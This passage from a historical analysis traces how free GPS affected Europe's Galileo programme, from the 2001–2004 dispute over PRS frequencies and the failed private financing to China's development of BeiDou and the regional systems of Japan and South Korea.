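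His categories also do not separate the motives that a free signal could satisfy from those it could not. He gave the wish for autonomy little weight because both realists and liberals treat states as autonomous, so he could not use it to choose between them. But a free signal does not provide autonomy. A transport official who wanted a vote on how GPS was run would count as a liberal in his scheme, yet a more accurate signal would have satisfied neither that official nor a general. Europeans asked for control in both 1999 and 2002, so the change he finds between those years is mostly in why they wanted it.

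### Whether open GPS created its own rival

Free access may even have encouraged Galileo. Lembke writes that the opening of GPS to civilians and the outbreak of wars near Europe's borders gave European policymakers and companies a reason to develop satellite navigation. Citing an interview with an ESA official, he adds that Europe had earlier held back partly because it did not expect the public to get access to GPS. On this view, the open signal created a market that Europe wanted a share of, but also a dependence on GPS that it feared.

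The economic evidence supports him. Manufacturers were making about 100,000 GPS receivers a month by 1996, and the following year more than 300 suppliers had sales of over $3 billion. To justify Galileo, the European Commission forecast that European companies and users would gain €154 billion from 2005 to 2023 with GPS alone and €235 billion with both systems. The forecasters assumed that Galileo would make the European share of the market twice as large as with GPS alone, at 30 per cent in 2005 and 60 per cent in 2023. In car navigation, the largest market at the time, they expected Galileo to raise the peak share of new cars with a device only from 90 to 93 per cent. The forecast gain thus depended heavily on taking business from American companies in a market that free GPS had built. The Commission warned that the figures, which came from research with industry, had a considerable margin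 of error.

Europe demanded an equal vote in Aerosat in 1971, two years before the GPS programme began, and ESA started its NAVSAT studies the year before Reagan's offer to the world's airlines. Europe therefore wanted control before it depended on GPS. In the 1990s its governments became willing to spend billions on it, and the spread of the free signal is a plausible reason, alongside the Balkan wars and the EU's growing ambitions. Even so, a closed GPS would not necessarily have kept Europe out. Airlines would still have wanted satellite navigation, and with no free signal to compete against, NAVSAT might have found private investors.

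In a 1995 National Academies study quoted by Lembke, American advisers had argued that international acceptance of GPS would slow the development of alternatives. They knew that Europeans worried about American control, but they doubted that any single country, "let alone the European Union", could unite against GPS. They were right that Europe was divided, which delayed Galileo by more than a year, and in 1998 Japan joined the United States in recognising GPS as a global standard. But they underestimated how much dependence on GPS would trouble the Europeans who had accepted it most fully.

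## 2001 to 2016: the dispute over Galileo's signals and the failure of private finance

In 1998 the United States refused to give Europe a formal part in controlling GPS. By 2001 Galileo's designers had a signal plan that would have given Europe some influence anyway, because the American military could not have jammed Galileo's most secure signal without jamming its own. In 2004 the United States got Europe to change the plan. Europe continued Galileo after that concession, and again after talks collapsed in 2007 with the companies that governments had expected to pay for most of its satellites.

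### Two encrypted signals on the same frequencies

After May 2000 the Pentagon relied on jamming to deny GPS to an enemy in a particular region. It designed M-code, its new encrypted signal, to use a different part of the radio band from the civil signals so that the jammers would not disrupt American forces.

Galileo's designers also planned an encrypted signal, the Public Regulated Service (PRS), for users authorised by governments. According to Gleason, the design document of February 2001 cited the danger from terrorists, subversives and hostile agencies as the reason for it. The planned users included police forces, customs services and intelligence agencies, and the document mentioned soldiers only as peacekeepers or on humanitarian missions. PRS had to keep working in a crisis, even if other Galileo services were unavailable. The designers put it on the frequencies that the Pentagon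 wanted for M-code.

Jamming PRS would then have jammed M-code as well, so if an enemy got hold of PRS receivers, American commanders would have had to either leave the enemy's signal alone or lose their own. The Pentagon had agreed to end Selective Availability only because it could deny GPS regionally, so the European plan threatened the arrangement that had made the better civil signal possible.

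European officials thought on technical grounds that these frequencies suited Galileo best, partly because they suffered least from interference in the upper atmosphere. They also had a political reason. One EU official, who wanted a joint mechanism for decisions about the military signals, said in the autumn of 2002, "If we don't overlay, the Americans will be able to do whatever they want". The European Commission acknowledged the same year that moving PRS would let the United States control its users. Europe was trying to use its choice of frequency to gain the say over denying signals that it had failed to win by negotiation. Weeden adds that the EU had a commercial motive, since it hoped to sell Galileo as "jam-proof". He thinks it is still uncertain whether the plan would have worked technically.

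Both sides accepted that someone had to be able to shut out hostile users, but they disagreed about who would decide which users were hostile. The Americans believed that an enemy or a terrorist could exploit any signal not under military control, including Galileo's Public Regulated Service (PRS), so they wanted to be able to jam it. The Europeans answered that they would encrypt PRS, approve its users and supervise it through a political body, and that Washington should trust them with the keys.

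### The letter to the defence ministers

European negotiators first showed the Americans a detailed frequency plan in October 2001. Gleason writes that the United States found it unacceptable and the talks broke off.

In early December Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy US defence secretary, wrote to the defence ministers of European NATO members. AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) quotes a copy dated 1 December and addressed to the Belgian minister, while Gleason dates the letter to 4 December. Wolfowitz wrote that a Galileo service on M-code's frequencies would "significantly complicate" keeping GPS available in a war while denying similar services to an enemy. He asked whether the EU meant to give Galileo military features and urged the ministers to pass on his concerns to their transport colleagues, who were due to discuss Galileo on 7 December. He said he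 believed acceptable solutions could be found.

In a written answer in Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament, a British minister confirmed that the government received a letter from Wolfowitz that month. The minister added that Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, raised Galileo with his British counterpart at a NATO meeting the following June. The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite* attributes the letter to Rumsfeld, apparently by mistake.

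American officials described their objection in different ways. General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters at NATO headquarters that the frequencies were the only issue and the satellites were "a European decision". But on 7 March 2002 the State Department announced that it saw "no compelling need for Galileo". It also objected to possible European trade rules and to anything that would undermine NATO's cohesion. Europeans had some reason to suspect that Washington wanted to stop the whole project. The secret memo of April 2000, in which Clinton's advisers hoped to discourage Galileo, shows that this had been an American aim at least under the previous president.

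Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002) reproduces the reply from the European Commission's energy and transport department. The department argued that no state owned the frequencies and that international rules let Galileo share them if it did not interfere with GPS. It said it had already offered flexible solutions during productive talks in October, and that Washington's main aim appeared to be protecting its "world monopoly on secure navigation services".

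The officials insisted that PRS would not be a military service, "or even quasi-military". Yet an annex to the same note argued that if Europe abandoned Galileo, it would lose its autonomy in defence within 20 to 30 years, because all defence systems would come to depend on satellite navigation. The officials also complained that an American company would not sell the decoding chips for secure receivers separately, only complete receivers at 10 to 50 times the price. These arguments are hard to reconcile with the claim that PRS was not military. The Commission had to call Galileo civil to keep the support of governments such as Britain's, but its best argument against relying on GPS was now strategic.

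On 18 December, as news of the letter broke, the French president, Jacques Chirac, spoke at the fortieth anniversary of his country's space agency. He warned that if Europe did not respond to American spending on space, its countries would become scientific and technological "vassals", and then industrial and economic ones. The Independent shortened this to "vassal status". Chirac was complaining about a gap in public spending, which he put at six to one. Gleason notes that the French had used much the same argument to justify creating the agency in the 1960s. The speech attracted attention because the United States had just been caught lobbying against Galileo.

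### Whether the pressure helped Galileo

Weeden writes that Washington's attempts to dissuade the Europeans only strengthened support for Galileo. Gleason is more cautious and thinks the pressure may have had this effect. He quotes an unnamed consultant on the programme who said the intervention had confirmed Galileo's strategic interest to European governments. Volker Liebig, an official at the German space agency, told Gleason in 2004 that the more the United States resisted, the more united Europe would become, as had happened with the Ariane rocket in the 1970s. Both men worked in European space programmes and had an interest in believing this.

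The sequence of events gives their view some support. In his letter, Wolfowitz had asked defence ministers to put his concerns to the transport ministers, but in February 2002 senior officers from France, Italy, Spain and other countries began lobbying the transport ministers in favour of Galileo. Weeden adds that several of these defence ministers agreed with the Americans but had no part in the decision.

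Other evidence is less favourable. The transport ministers failed to agree on Galileo on 7 December, days after the letter, and they were arguing about money and management, as they had been for a year. Even the French defence ministry was unconvinced. *Europe in space* (2004), an essay collection by Bildt, Dillon and colleagues from a London research institute, reports that the French defence minister said in January 2002 that he saw no compelling military case for Galileo, and that his own foreign ministry then contradicted him. Germany broke the deadlock by changing its mind in early March, but Gleason could not establish why it did so. Britain gave way because it no longer had enough allies to block the decision.

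American pressure probably helped those who already wanted Galileo for strategic reasons, and made opposing it look like giving in to Washington. Nobody has shown that it changed a particular government's vote.

### The agreement of June 2004

According to Gleason, the Americans had not taken the need to cooperate very seriously before March 2002, apparently because they doubted that Europe would ever agree to pay for Galileo. As a condition of technical talks, they had demanded that Europe accept five principles, including free access to signals that safety depends on, open markets for receivers, and no interference with GPS. Gleason argues that accepting them would have left the EU with little to negotiate with and might have removed the revenue it needed to attract investors.

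Formal talks resumed in June 2002 but soon stalled over PRS again. At the end of that year, every NATO member except France agreed that the alliance should be able to deny access to any other satellite navigation system during a conflict. By April 2003, a European official was saying that Europe no longer considered "mutually assured jamming" strategically important, provided there was an overall political deal. The breakthrough came at two partly classified meetings, in London in September and The Hague in November.

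The negotiators settled the technical question by agreeing on spectral separation coefficients, which measure how much two signals overlap. If G₁(f) and G₂(f) are the shares of each signal's power at frequency f, the coefficient is

κ = ∫ G₁(f) · G₂(f) df

The overlap between two signals is large when both put their power on the same frequencies and close to zero when they don't. PRS, Galileo's encrypted signal for government users, overlapped with M-code, the American military signal. Moving PRS reduced the overlap enough for the United States to jam PRS without disrupting M-code. In January 2004 Europe also agreed to move Galileo's open civil signal, which could have interfered with M-code too.

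Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, signed the agreement in Ireland on 26 June 2004. The table compares it with the two sides' earlier positions.

| Issue | What Europe had wanted | What the United States had wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted signals | PRS on M-code's frequencies | PRS somewhere else | Europe moved PRS |
| Open civil signals | Frequencies close to those of GPS | No interference with M-code | A common frequency for Galileo's open signal and a future GPS one |
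| Receivers and services | Freedom to charge royalties or require the use of Galileo | Free choice for users and open markets | No discrimination, and open access to signal specifications |
| Later changes to Galileo's signals | A European decision | An American veto | No veto, but joint working groups |

Both sides also committed to keeping an open service free, and the United States offered to share technology such as information on atomic clocks. The two systems' civil signals were now interoperable, meaning that one receiver could combine them. On a city street where buildings block much of the sky, a user with twice as many satellites to choose from is far more likely to get a position.

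Europe gave up its leverage over American jamming. In return, it got a national security document that limited unilateral action by either side, and a place in working groups on security and future designs. This was more consultation than Washington had offered in 1998, but not the joint mechanism European officials had wanted.

It is unclear why Europe conceded. Gleason asked members of the American negotiating team, who declined to answer because the question was politically sensitive. He concludes that the hope of mutual economic gain mattered most, since transport officials led the European side and he found no proof of military pressure. NATO's position in late 2002 may have influenced the Europeans, though he found no direct link. The timetable must also have pressed them to settle. Under international rules they would lose Galileo's frequencies unless they had a satellite working in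 orbit by mid-February 2006, so they had to start building it by 2004 and needed to know what signals it would carry. They launched it on 28 December 2005, almost seven weeks before the deadline.

After 2004 Galileo could no longer protect its users from an American jammer nearby. Tomas Valasek, a defence analyst writing in the collection by Bildt and colleagues, argued that regional jamming would do very little to European civil users unless they were in the middle of a battlefield, and that a worldwide shutdown was extremely unlikely. He still saw a case for Galileo, partly because Europe had no say in the daily running of GPS and partly because Galileo could be Europe's "Plan B" if the United States restricted other countries' military use of GPS. An independent system addressed both concerns even if Washington could jam PRS.

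### What Washington gave up

In December 2004 President George W. Bush issued a new policy on satellite navigation, much of which Weeden traces to the agreement with Europe. Clinton's 1996 policy had promoted GPS as the world standard. Bush's policy aimed to keep the American military service pre-eminent, while American civil services would match or exceed foreign ones and remain "essential components" of international navigation services. Weeden reads the words "military" and "components" as an admission that the United States could not control the world's access to satellite navigation and that GPS would have to compete for civil users.

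Rival systems would now exist, so American diplomats worked to make them compatible with GPS, meaning that the signals would not interfere with each other or with the American ability to jam civil signals in a war. American officials began similar consultations with Russia that same month and with India in 2005. Washington had stopped trying to prevent rival civil systems and settled for keeping them off its military signals.

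### Finding someone to pay

Because GPS was free, the Commission had planned since 1999 to attract companies with public money and paid services. It asked investors for a strategy that would secure "sufficient revenue streams" (CORDIS, *Public-private partnership for Galileo*). In November 2000 it proposed that the public pay the whole €1.1 billion cost of development and that companies then invest €1.5 billion in deploying the satellites. It expected to need no more public money after that. In March 2002 the transport ministers decided that companies should pay at least two-thirds of the deployment cost.

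Consultants from PricewaterhouseCoopers had already reported that direct revenues could not justify Galileo, although the benefits to the wider economy would be significant. For example, a haulage company could save fuel thanks to a better signal without paying the satellite operator. Opponents in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands concluded that the project could never break even, while the transport commissioner, Loyola de Palacio, cited studies showing that it would be profitable. Mike Healey, who ran Galileo Industries, a joint company of the main satellite makers, said in 2002 that there was a "compelling case" for paying entirely with public money.

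European officials considered several ways to raise money from Galileo even though the American signal was free. They could sell the most accurate signals by subscription, charge royalties on receiver chips, make the use of Galileo compulsory in Europe, or tax every satellite navigation receiver sold there, including GPS receivers. The United States called such plans unfair trade practices, and the promise of open markets in the 2004 agreement presumably made the compulsory ones harder to adopt.

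Two groups of companies bid in September 2004 for the concession, a contract to deploy and run Galileo in return for its revenues. They combined their bids in June 2005, which left the EU with nobody else to negotiate with. Throughout 2006 the EU and the companies argued over who would bear the loss if Galileo failed commercially. The companies pointed to the weak business case, the risk of launch failures, and the decade-long wait for a return. They wanted the EU to help with the cost of their bank loans and to pay in full for replacing worn-out satellites. The EU offered an additional €1 billion for 2007 to 2013, but the companies asked for €2.5 billion.

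By early 2007 the eight companies in the merged group could not agree on a director, and Spain was demanding a full control centre on top of those planned for Germany and Italy. Jacques Barrot, de Palacio's successor, gave the companies until 10 May to set up a company, name a chief executive and propose a timetable. They missed the deadline, and on 16 May the Commission recommended that the public pay for the whole deployment, at an additional cost of €2.4 billion.

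The Commission blamed technical difficulties that the EU had underestimated, an inefficient industrial organisation, the dispute over risk, and weak public oversight. Free GPS caused much of the dispute over risk because it made Galileo's revenue so uncertain, though the Commission did not list it. National rivalry over contracts and control centres had little to do with GPS and might have delayed a profitable project too.

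### Why governments paid

Britain and the Netherlands told the other ministers in June 2007 that full public funding for Galileo was too risky, then unexpectedly dropped their objections in November. Gleason could not find out why. Finance ministers and the European Parliament found most of the money in unspent farm subsidies. Germany agreed once it was clear that its firms would probably win a large share of the contracts. On 29 November the transport ministers outvoted Spain, something they rarely did to a member state on such a matter, and Spain changed its vote the next day.

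Gleason judges that power and security weighed most in this decision. He argues that if Europe had mainly wanted profit and efficiency, Galileo would probably have ended when the business case collapsed. He also points to the growth of the EU's own military forces, Chinese and Russian behaviour, and the sudden loss of interest in foreign partners, including China.

His conclusion is plausible, but there is also evidence of less military motives. No defence ministry contributed to Galileo's budget, Britain still refused to let its forces use PRS, and in 2006 the rules for managing PRS were largely unwritten. Supporters also argued that Europe had spent too much to stop and would lose face if it did, and Gleason himself thinks prestige counted for more in 2007 than in 2002. In a survey of 26,000 EU citizens in June 2007, 80 per cent wanted an independent European system and 63 per cent thought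 additional public money was justified. Free GPS had made a European signal nearly impossible to sell, but it did not give Europeans a system they could control or take pride in.

Galileo became much more expensive than the Commission had first suggested. The 1999 designs were estimated to cost between €2.2 billion and €2.95 billion, including the controlled signal and certification. By November 2007 governments were dividing €3.4 billion in contracts for deployment alone. In December 2013 the EU allotted about €7 billion more to Galileo and EGNOS for 2014 to 2020. That sum covered running both systems as well as completing Galileo, so no final figure is directly comparable with the first estimates.

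The Commission opened the first Galileo services in December 2016, eight years later than originally planned. European civilians could use GPS for free throughout, which made the delay easier for governments to tolerate.

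## China: from reliance on GPS to BeiDou

The Chinese government approved a satellite navigation project in 1986, when GPS was still incomplete, and finished its global system, BeiDou, in 2020. The programme began ten years before the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, which a popular account gives as its origin. In that account, China lost two missiles because the United States interfered with GPS, and decided never to depend on it again. This would make BeiDou a direct response to being denied GPS, but nobody has established that the United States interfered.

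### The lost missiles of 1996

During the crisis the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, fired three missiles into the sea about 18.5 kilometres from Taiwan's Keelung military base as a warning. The claim that Washington denied the PLA access to GPS comes from an unnamed retired senior officer who spoke to the South China Morning Post years later, as Chan reports in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*. The officer recalled that the first missile hit its target but that "we lost track of the second and the third" as everyone was applauding. Chan wrote that PLA officials had often warned that Washington could deny access to GPS, but that no senior officer had previously said it had done so in 1996.

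Some later accounts treat this recollection more cautiously than others. The South China Morning Post's *Was China's military modernisation driven by its 'humiliation' in 1996?* (2021) mentions only "suggestions" of deliberate disruption. *Navigating the World* (Andrews, 2021), an overview from a Chinese business school, calls the incident "alleged". *GPS & China's "Unforgettable Humiliation"*, from the RNT Foundation, an American group that campaigns on the vulnerability of GPS, attributes the accusation to China as a whole and says the episode "birthed" BeiDou.

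The United States had few ways to cause such a loss in March 1996. Selective Availability was already on and would not make a missile disappear, and the whole world would have noticed a shutdown. That leaves jamming from nearby, and the United States did send two aircraft carrier groups to the area. Clinton did not order the Pentagon to develop regional denial until that month, though improvised jamming remains possible.

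The type of missile is another reason to doubt the officer's account. The missiles were probably short-range ballistic missiles, which steer mainly by measuring their own acceleration. GPS improves their accuracy only modestly, so one that lost the signal should have landed somewhat further from its target. Losing track of a missile altogether sounds more like a failure of the missile or its radio link, although the officer may have been speaking loosely.

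The PLA may have believed the story even if it was false. A user cannot easily tell hostile interference from faulty equipment, and the owner of the system cannot easily prove that it did not interfere. Suspicion alone was enough reason for a defence ministry that expected to fight the United States over Taiwan to want its own satellites.

### The older programme

China had a satellite navigation project by 1970, when Qian Xuesen, the founder of its space industry, named it Lighthouse 1. The defence technology authorities closed the project in December 1980 because of financial and technical difficulties, according to the state-owned China Daily. In 1983 scientists led by Chen Fangyun proposed a system that needed only two satellites. A team confirmed the calculations the following year, and the government approved a project in 1986, according to Beijing Review's *The Hot Zone* (2009).

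Engineers tested the idea in 1989 with two communications satellites already in orbit. eoPortal, an online directory of space missions, says the test showed that the system's precision would be comparable to that of GPS.

Sources differ slightly on when China decided to build the system. Beijing Review gives January 1994, when the project also received the name BeiDou, the Chinese name for the Big Dipper. China Daily gives February 1994, a workshop paper published by the National Academies has the work starting in 1994, and eoPortal says the programme officially started in 1993. The sources may be counting different steps in the approval, but even the latest date is two years before the missile launches.

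The 1991 Gulf War, which came between the test and the approval, showed Chinese officers how much an army could gain from GPS. Its facts are not disputed, unlike those of the two incidents that later became famous. The war probably helped the programme's supporters, though it is hard to say how much.

Other retellings start with the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship. In July 1993 the United States said it had "conclusive evidence" that the ship was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Ports in the region turned the ship away under American pressure, and it spent 24 days in international waters. Saudi and American inspectors eventually searched the cargo and found no chemical weapons ingredients. Chinese accounts add that the Americans jammed the ship's GPS, and the South China Morning Post journalist Frank Chen repeats this claim as fact.

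The EurAsian Times' *"Breathing Fire" After Yinhe Embarrassment* claims that China began work on its navigation system in 1994 in response to the Yinhe incident. The timing fits better than the 1996 story's, since the government approved construction only months after the incident, which may well have helped secure the funding. But by then the project was already seven years old. The jamming claim is no better supported than the missile claim, and a working receiver would not have ended the standoff, because the ship was stranded until a port would accept it.

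### Free GPS as an argument against BeiDou

In the 1980s and 1990s, some Chinese leaders opposed the project because they saw no need to pay for a replacement for GPS, which was free, according to Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski's 2014 University of California policy brief, *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs*. The project also had to compete for money with human spaceflight, which had priority, and it could advance to prototypes only after the government had diverted funds from other programmes. Qian, Chen and a PLA officer, Bu Qingjun, had to build coalitions and appeal to the top leadership to get the project approved.

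Free GPS was therefore working in China roughly as American officials had hoped. It gave opponents of a rival system a good argument, which some were using before Washington had explicitly promised not to charge. The effect is hard to measure, because a poor country might have delayed the project anyway, and Pollpeter and colleagues warn that information about the programme is scarce. The effect also did not last. By the 2000s GPS was still free, and after May 2000 it was much more accurate, but the Chinese government could now afford large technology programmes and its leaders widely believed that China had to end its dependence on foreign systems.

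### How BeiDou-1 found a position with two satellites

Chen's design needed only two satellites to fix a position, while GPS needs four, because a control centre on the ground did the timing, which eliminated the user's clock error, and the user's height came from a map.

The centre sent a signal through one of two satellites that stayed above fixed points on the equator. The user's terminal, which was a transmitter as well as a receiver, replied through both satellites, and the centre measured how long each reply took to arrive. Let D₁ and D₂ be the known distances from the centre to the satellites, and R₁ and R₂ the unknown distances from the user to them. If t₁ and t₂ are the two measured times, less the terminal's known delay in replying, and c is the speed of light, then

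c·t₁ = 2(D₁ + R₁)

c·t₂ = D₁ + R₁ + R₂ + D₂

The first equation gives R₁, and the second then gives R₂. Each distance places the user on a sphere around a satellite. The map places the user on a third sphere, centred on the Earth, with a radius equal to the Earth's radius plus the local height. The three spheres meet at two points that mirror each other across the equator. China lies north of the equator, so the control centre chose the northern point and sent it back to the terminal.

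The method worked only in part of the world, and errors in the map made its positions less accurate. By a rough calculation for two satellites 60 degrees apart, a 100-metre error in height shifts the position by about 90 metres at Beijing's latitude and about 250 metres on the southern island of Hainan, and the method fails near the equator.

China launched the two satellites in October and December 2000 and a third in May 2003, according to the National Time Service Center's *70th Anniversary of Beijing Time* (2019). Pollpeter and colleagues give an accuracy of 20 metres. Users could also send short messages of up to 120 characters, because their terminals were already in two-way contact with the centre.

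Every BeiDou-1 user had to contact the centre to get a position, so the system had a limited capacity, which its designers put at 800,000 users. The operator also knew where each user was and could in principle ignore a particular terminal, which the operator of GPS cannot do. Beijing Review presented the tracking as an advantage for the manager of a taxi company, who could see where all the taxis were. But a soldier had to transmit a radio signal to find his position, and an enemy might detect it.

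### What 1996 can have changed

BeiDou-1 would not have solved the problem that the retired officer described. The signal made four trips between the ground and satellites nearly 36,000 kilometres up before the centre could calculate a position, and sending the answer took two more. The whole exchange lasted about three quarters of a second, so a ballistic missile travelling at two kilometres a second would have moved 1.5 kilometres by the time it received its position.

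If the officers blamed GPS for the lost missiles, they had a reason to want satellites that, like the American ones, let a receiver find its position without transmitting. China built such a system next, so the crisis may have influenced its scale. Andrews quotes Namrata Goswami, a space policy analyst, as saying that China decided in 1996 to build its own system within 25 years. But that deadline fits the 2020 completion date so closely that the claim may be partly hindsight. Pollpeter and colleagues attribute the global system to the money, military needs and commercial hopes of the 2000s.

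China launched its first navigation satellite more than four years after the crisis and used the 1983 design, which also suggests that the crisis was not decisive. The carrier groups, the Gulf War and the lost missiles all gave PLA officers reason to want an independent system, so nobody can isolate the effect of the missiles. The lost missiles probably made BeiDou seem more urgent and helped to justify a larger system.

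### From Asia to global coverage

Chinese planners describe the programme as three steps, "from regional to global, from active to passive", in the words of the workshop paper. The user's terminal transmits signals in an active system but only receives them in a passive one.

| Stage | How it locates a user | Coverage | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeiDou-1 | The terminal replies through two satellites and a control centre calculates its position | China and nearby parts of Asia | 2003 |
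| BeiDou-2 | The receiver calculates its own position from one-way signals, as with GPS | Asia-Pacific region | 2012 |
| BeiDou-3 | As BeiDou-2 | Worldwide | 2020 |

BeiDou-2 covered its region with only 14 satellites because China put most of them in orbits that keep them over Asia. Some stay above a fixed point on the equator. Others circle the Earth once a day on a tilted path, which takes them north and south over the same band of longitude. These are often high in the sky for users in Asia, so tall buildings are less likely to block them. If all 14 had been in medium orbits like those of GPS, a user would have had about five above the horizon on average, and at times fewer than the four needed to fix a position.

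The new method needed very good clocks on the satellites, which BeiDou-1 had not carried, and China had trouble making them. Pollpeter and colleagues write that the first BeiDou-2 satellite reportedly had only Chinese clocks and that its timing went wrong. Later satellites combined Chinese clocks with Swiss ones. The system, which was meant to end China's dependence on foreigners, therefore relied on a Swiss supplier for some years, though the supplier could not switch off clocks already in orbit. In 2007 radio interference also degraded the signals and threatened the whole programme, until a team of students at a military university found a way to shield the electronics.

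China launched the last satellite BeiDou needed for worldwide service on 23 June 2020, 34 years after the first project approval. Pollpeter and colleagues put the cost of the global upgrade at about $8 billion, and Goswami later put the system's cost at about $9 billion. China, like the United States, provides its basic signal for free.

BeiDou's main purpose was military. A 2017 staff report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded that BeiDou's most important use was to guide Chinese conventional missiles if China lost access to GPS. A promise of free civil service could not have met that need, because the United States openly reserved the right to deny the signal to an enemy.

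### China's share in Galileo

China had also tried to get a share in Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. On 18 September 2003, shortly after BeiDou-1 was completed, Chinese and EU officials agreed in Beijing that China would take part. The European transport commissioner, Loyola de Palacio, said that China would help Galileo in the growing market for location services, according to China Daily's *China, EU launch space partnership* (2003).

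China pledged €200 million, or about 6 per cent of what Galileo was then expected to cost. The European Commission said the money would buy a stake in the Galileo Joint Undertaking, which the EU and the European Space Agency had set up to manage the development phase. China's National Remote Sensing Center joined the Undertaking in October 2004. According to Times Higher Education's *China and Europe*, €70 million of the pledge was for China's part in the development phase.

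The agreement covered research, manufacturing, services, market development, standards and radio frequencies. The text published by the UK government left PRS (Galileo's encrypted signal), the system's security features and its "critical control features" to a separate agreement. Exchanging classified information also required a separate agreement. The clause left open the possibility of later Chinese access, but the journalist Karen Carstens reported that EU officials had said China would not get PRS.

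The first three Galileo contracts for Chinese companies followed in July 2005. Taipei Times (2005) reported that one was for a land transport system based on Galileo and another for better navigation and communication on China's fishing vessels. Both were for uses of the signal and gave the companies no role in running the satellites. SpaceDaily reported that China was to sign seven contracts in all, and that a speaker at a China-EU aviation summit wanted China to stay in the project "until the end".

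Europe was now in the position Washington had occupied in 1998, offering a foreign government industrial work and some consultation while keeping the encrypted signal and the controls for itself. China did get a stake in the body managing the programme, which the United States had not offered Europe. But that body managed only development, and the EU wound it up at the end of 2006. Under the agreement's terms, China's deal did not affect any rule by which the EU set up a successor. China was also worse placed militarily than Europe had been, since NATO forces could at least use the encrypted GPS signal.

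European governments were cautious because China was not an ally and the EU had just spent years assuring Washington that it could keep PRS out of hostile hands. *EU-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System*, a 2007 article, reports that American analysts had asked why the EU was duplicating a "free" system at all, and why it was so eager to bring in China. By 2007, the EU's relations with Washington were slowly recovering from the quarrel over Iraq, and China was building BeiDou-2.

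The exclusion does not fully explain BeiDou-2. China already knew of the limits from the text it signed in 2003, and Andrews dates the second stage from 2004, before the first Galileo contracts. China was probably pursuing both systems, Galileo for experience and a place in the market, and BeiDou for its armed forces. Europe never made an offer that included PRS, which might have shown how far the Chinese government would accept shared control in place of its own satellites.

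The partnership ended in a dispute over frequencies. China planned BeiDou signals that overlapped PRS, much as Europe had once planned to overlap PRS with the American military signal. According to Inside GNSS's *Brussels View*, European Commission officials called this "a major problem for the security of the EU", and years of negotiation achieved little. Brian Weeden, speaking at the event the magazine was covering, said that China did not recover easily from slights and described the overlap as a calculated response. This is an inference about motive, and Chinese engineers may have favoured those frequencies partly for technical reasons, as European engineers had.

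### Users at home and abroad

Free GPS kept most Chinese customers but didn't stop the Chinese government from building BeiDou. In 2010 GPS had 95 per cent of the Chinese market for satellite navigation receivers. BeiDou had only 120,000 users in 2012, 15 per cent of the number it could handle. Pollpeter and colleagues explain that Chinese receivers cost more and worked less well than imported ones. The cheapest BeiDou receiver cost several times as much as a comparable GPS one. Even PLA border patrols, which used BeiDou to communicate and find their position, seemed to use GPS when they needed more precision.

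Some early users valued BeiDou more for its text messaging than for navigation. Fishing boats did not need great accuracy and could use it to send messages from far out at sea. Press reports on the rescue work after the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake also stressed the messaging service.

To build a market for BeiDou, the government then subsidised companies in industrial parks, offered them cheap loans and wrote procurement rules that favoured domestic firms with Chinese patents. Officials aimed for BeiDou to hold 15 to 20 per cent of the Chinese market by 2015 and 70 to 80 per cent by 2020. Pollpeter and colleagues calculated that BeiDou receivers would need 70 per cent of the market to offset the 60 billion yuan the state would have spent by then.

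Some users have had little choice about using BeiDou. The South China Morning Post reported that a lorry driver took his own life after police fined him heavily because his BeiDou unit had failed. By the end of 2019, more than 6.5 million commercial vehicles in China carried the system, according to Andrews.

Andrews also cites an official figure that 70 per cent of Chinese mobile phones used BeiDou when the global system opened. Phones usually combine several satellite systems, so this appears to meet the target without showing that those phones had stopped using GPS. Adding BeiDou to a chip costs the phone's owner almost nothing. The figure does show that most Chinese phones have a fallback if GPS fails, which matters more than market share to a government worried about being denied access.

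State media's claim that people in more than 120 countries and regions use BeiDou calls for the same caution, since it may count anyone with a suitable phone. Blaine Curcio, a space industry consultant, told Andrews that BeiDou had too few technical advantages over GPS or Galileo to make foreign users switch. He thought China might subsidise equipment or, more probably, sell BeiDou as part of a larger package, such as a fleet of self-driving vehicles. China has also planned ground stations abroad to improve accuracy, including 1,000 in Southeast Asia.

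Foreign governments that adopt BeiDou take on a new dependence on China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reported a concern that Beijing could track users by sending malicious software through the navigation signal or the messaging service. The messaging service seems the more plausible route, because it works in both directions. Thailand nevertheless plans to use BeiDou in its public sector, and Pakistan became the first country outside China whose armed forces use it. Pakistan now has an alternative, controlled by Beijing, if Washington denies it GPS.

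## Who built, who did not, and how the systems stand in 2026

Russia, the European Union and China built or rebuilt global systems although GPS was free. Looking only at those three would bias a test of whether free access deters rivals, because it may have deterred everyone else. Most governments have never tried to build a navigation system. Japan, India and South Korea chose regional ones, and Britain studied a global one and gave it up.

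### Japan and South Korea

Japan had the factories and rockets to build a rival to GPS in the 1990s, but it chose to cooperate with the United States. In September 1998, President Clinton and Prime Minister Keizo Obuchi issued a joint statement that the United States would keep the civil signal free of direct fees and Japan would promote it as a world standard. Europe refused a similar arrangement that year.

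From 2010 Japan nevertheless launched its own satellites, the Quasi-Zenith Satellite System (QZSS). Their orbits keep at least one almost overhead, where tall buildings and mountains do not block its signal. They broadcast signals compatible with GPS, so a receiver can treat them as extra GPS satellites. The four-satellite service that opened in November 2018 improved GPS over Japan but could not replace it.

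Japan's government has since raised its goal to seven satellites, enough to fix positions over Japan without GPS. One of them was lost in a rocket failure in December 2025 (Location Business News, *GNSS Constellation Update*). Free GPS and the American alliance seem to have delayed and shrunk Japan's project without removing its wish for a fallback.

South Korea approved a regional system in 2021. It plans to have eight satellites by 2035, at a cost of about 3.7 trillion won (more than $3 billion). Its stated aims are precise positioning and less dependence on foreign systems. North Korea has repeatedly jammed GPS in the South since 2010, but the new satellites will help with this only if their signals are harder to jam. Washington promised its support at a summit in May 2021, though it had been much less supportive of Galileo twenty years earlier.

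### India and the Kargil story

India's system, NavIC, has an origin story much like the Chinese one. In the summer of 1999 Indian troops were fighting to retake mountain posts near Kargil, in Kashmir, from Pakistani forces. According to many Indian press accounts, India asked the United States for GPS data on the area, and Washington refused.

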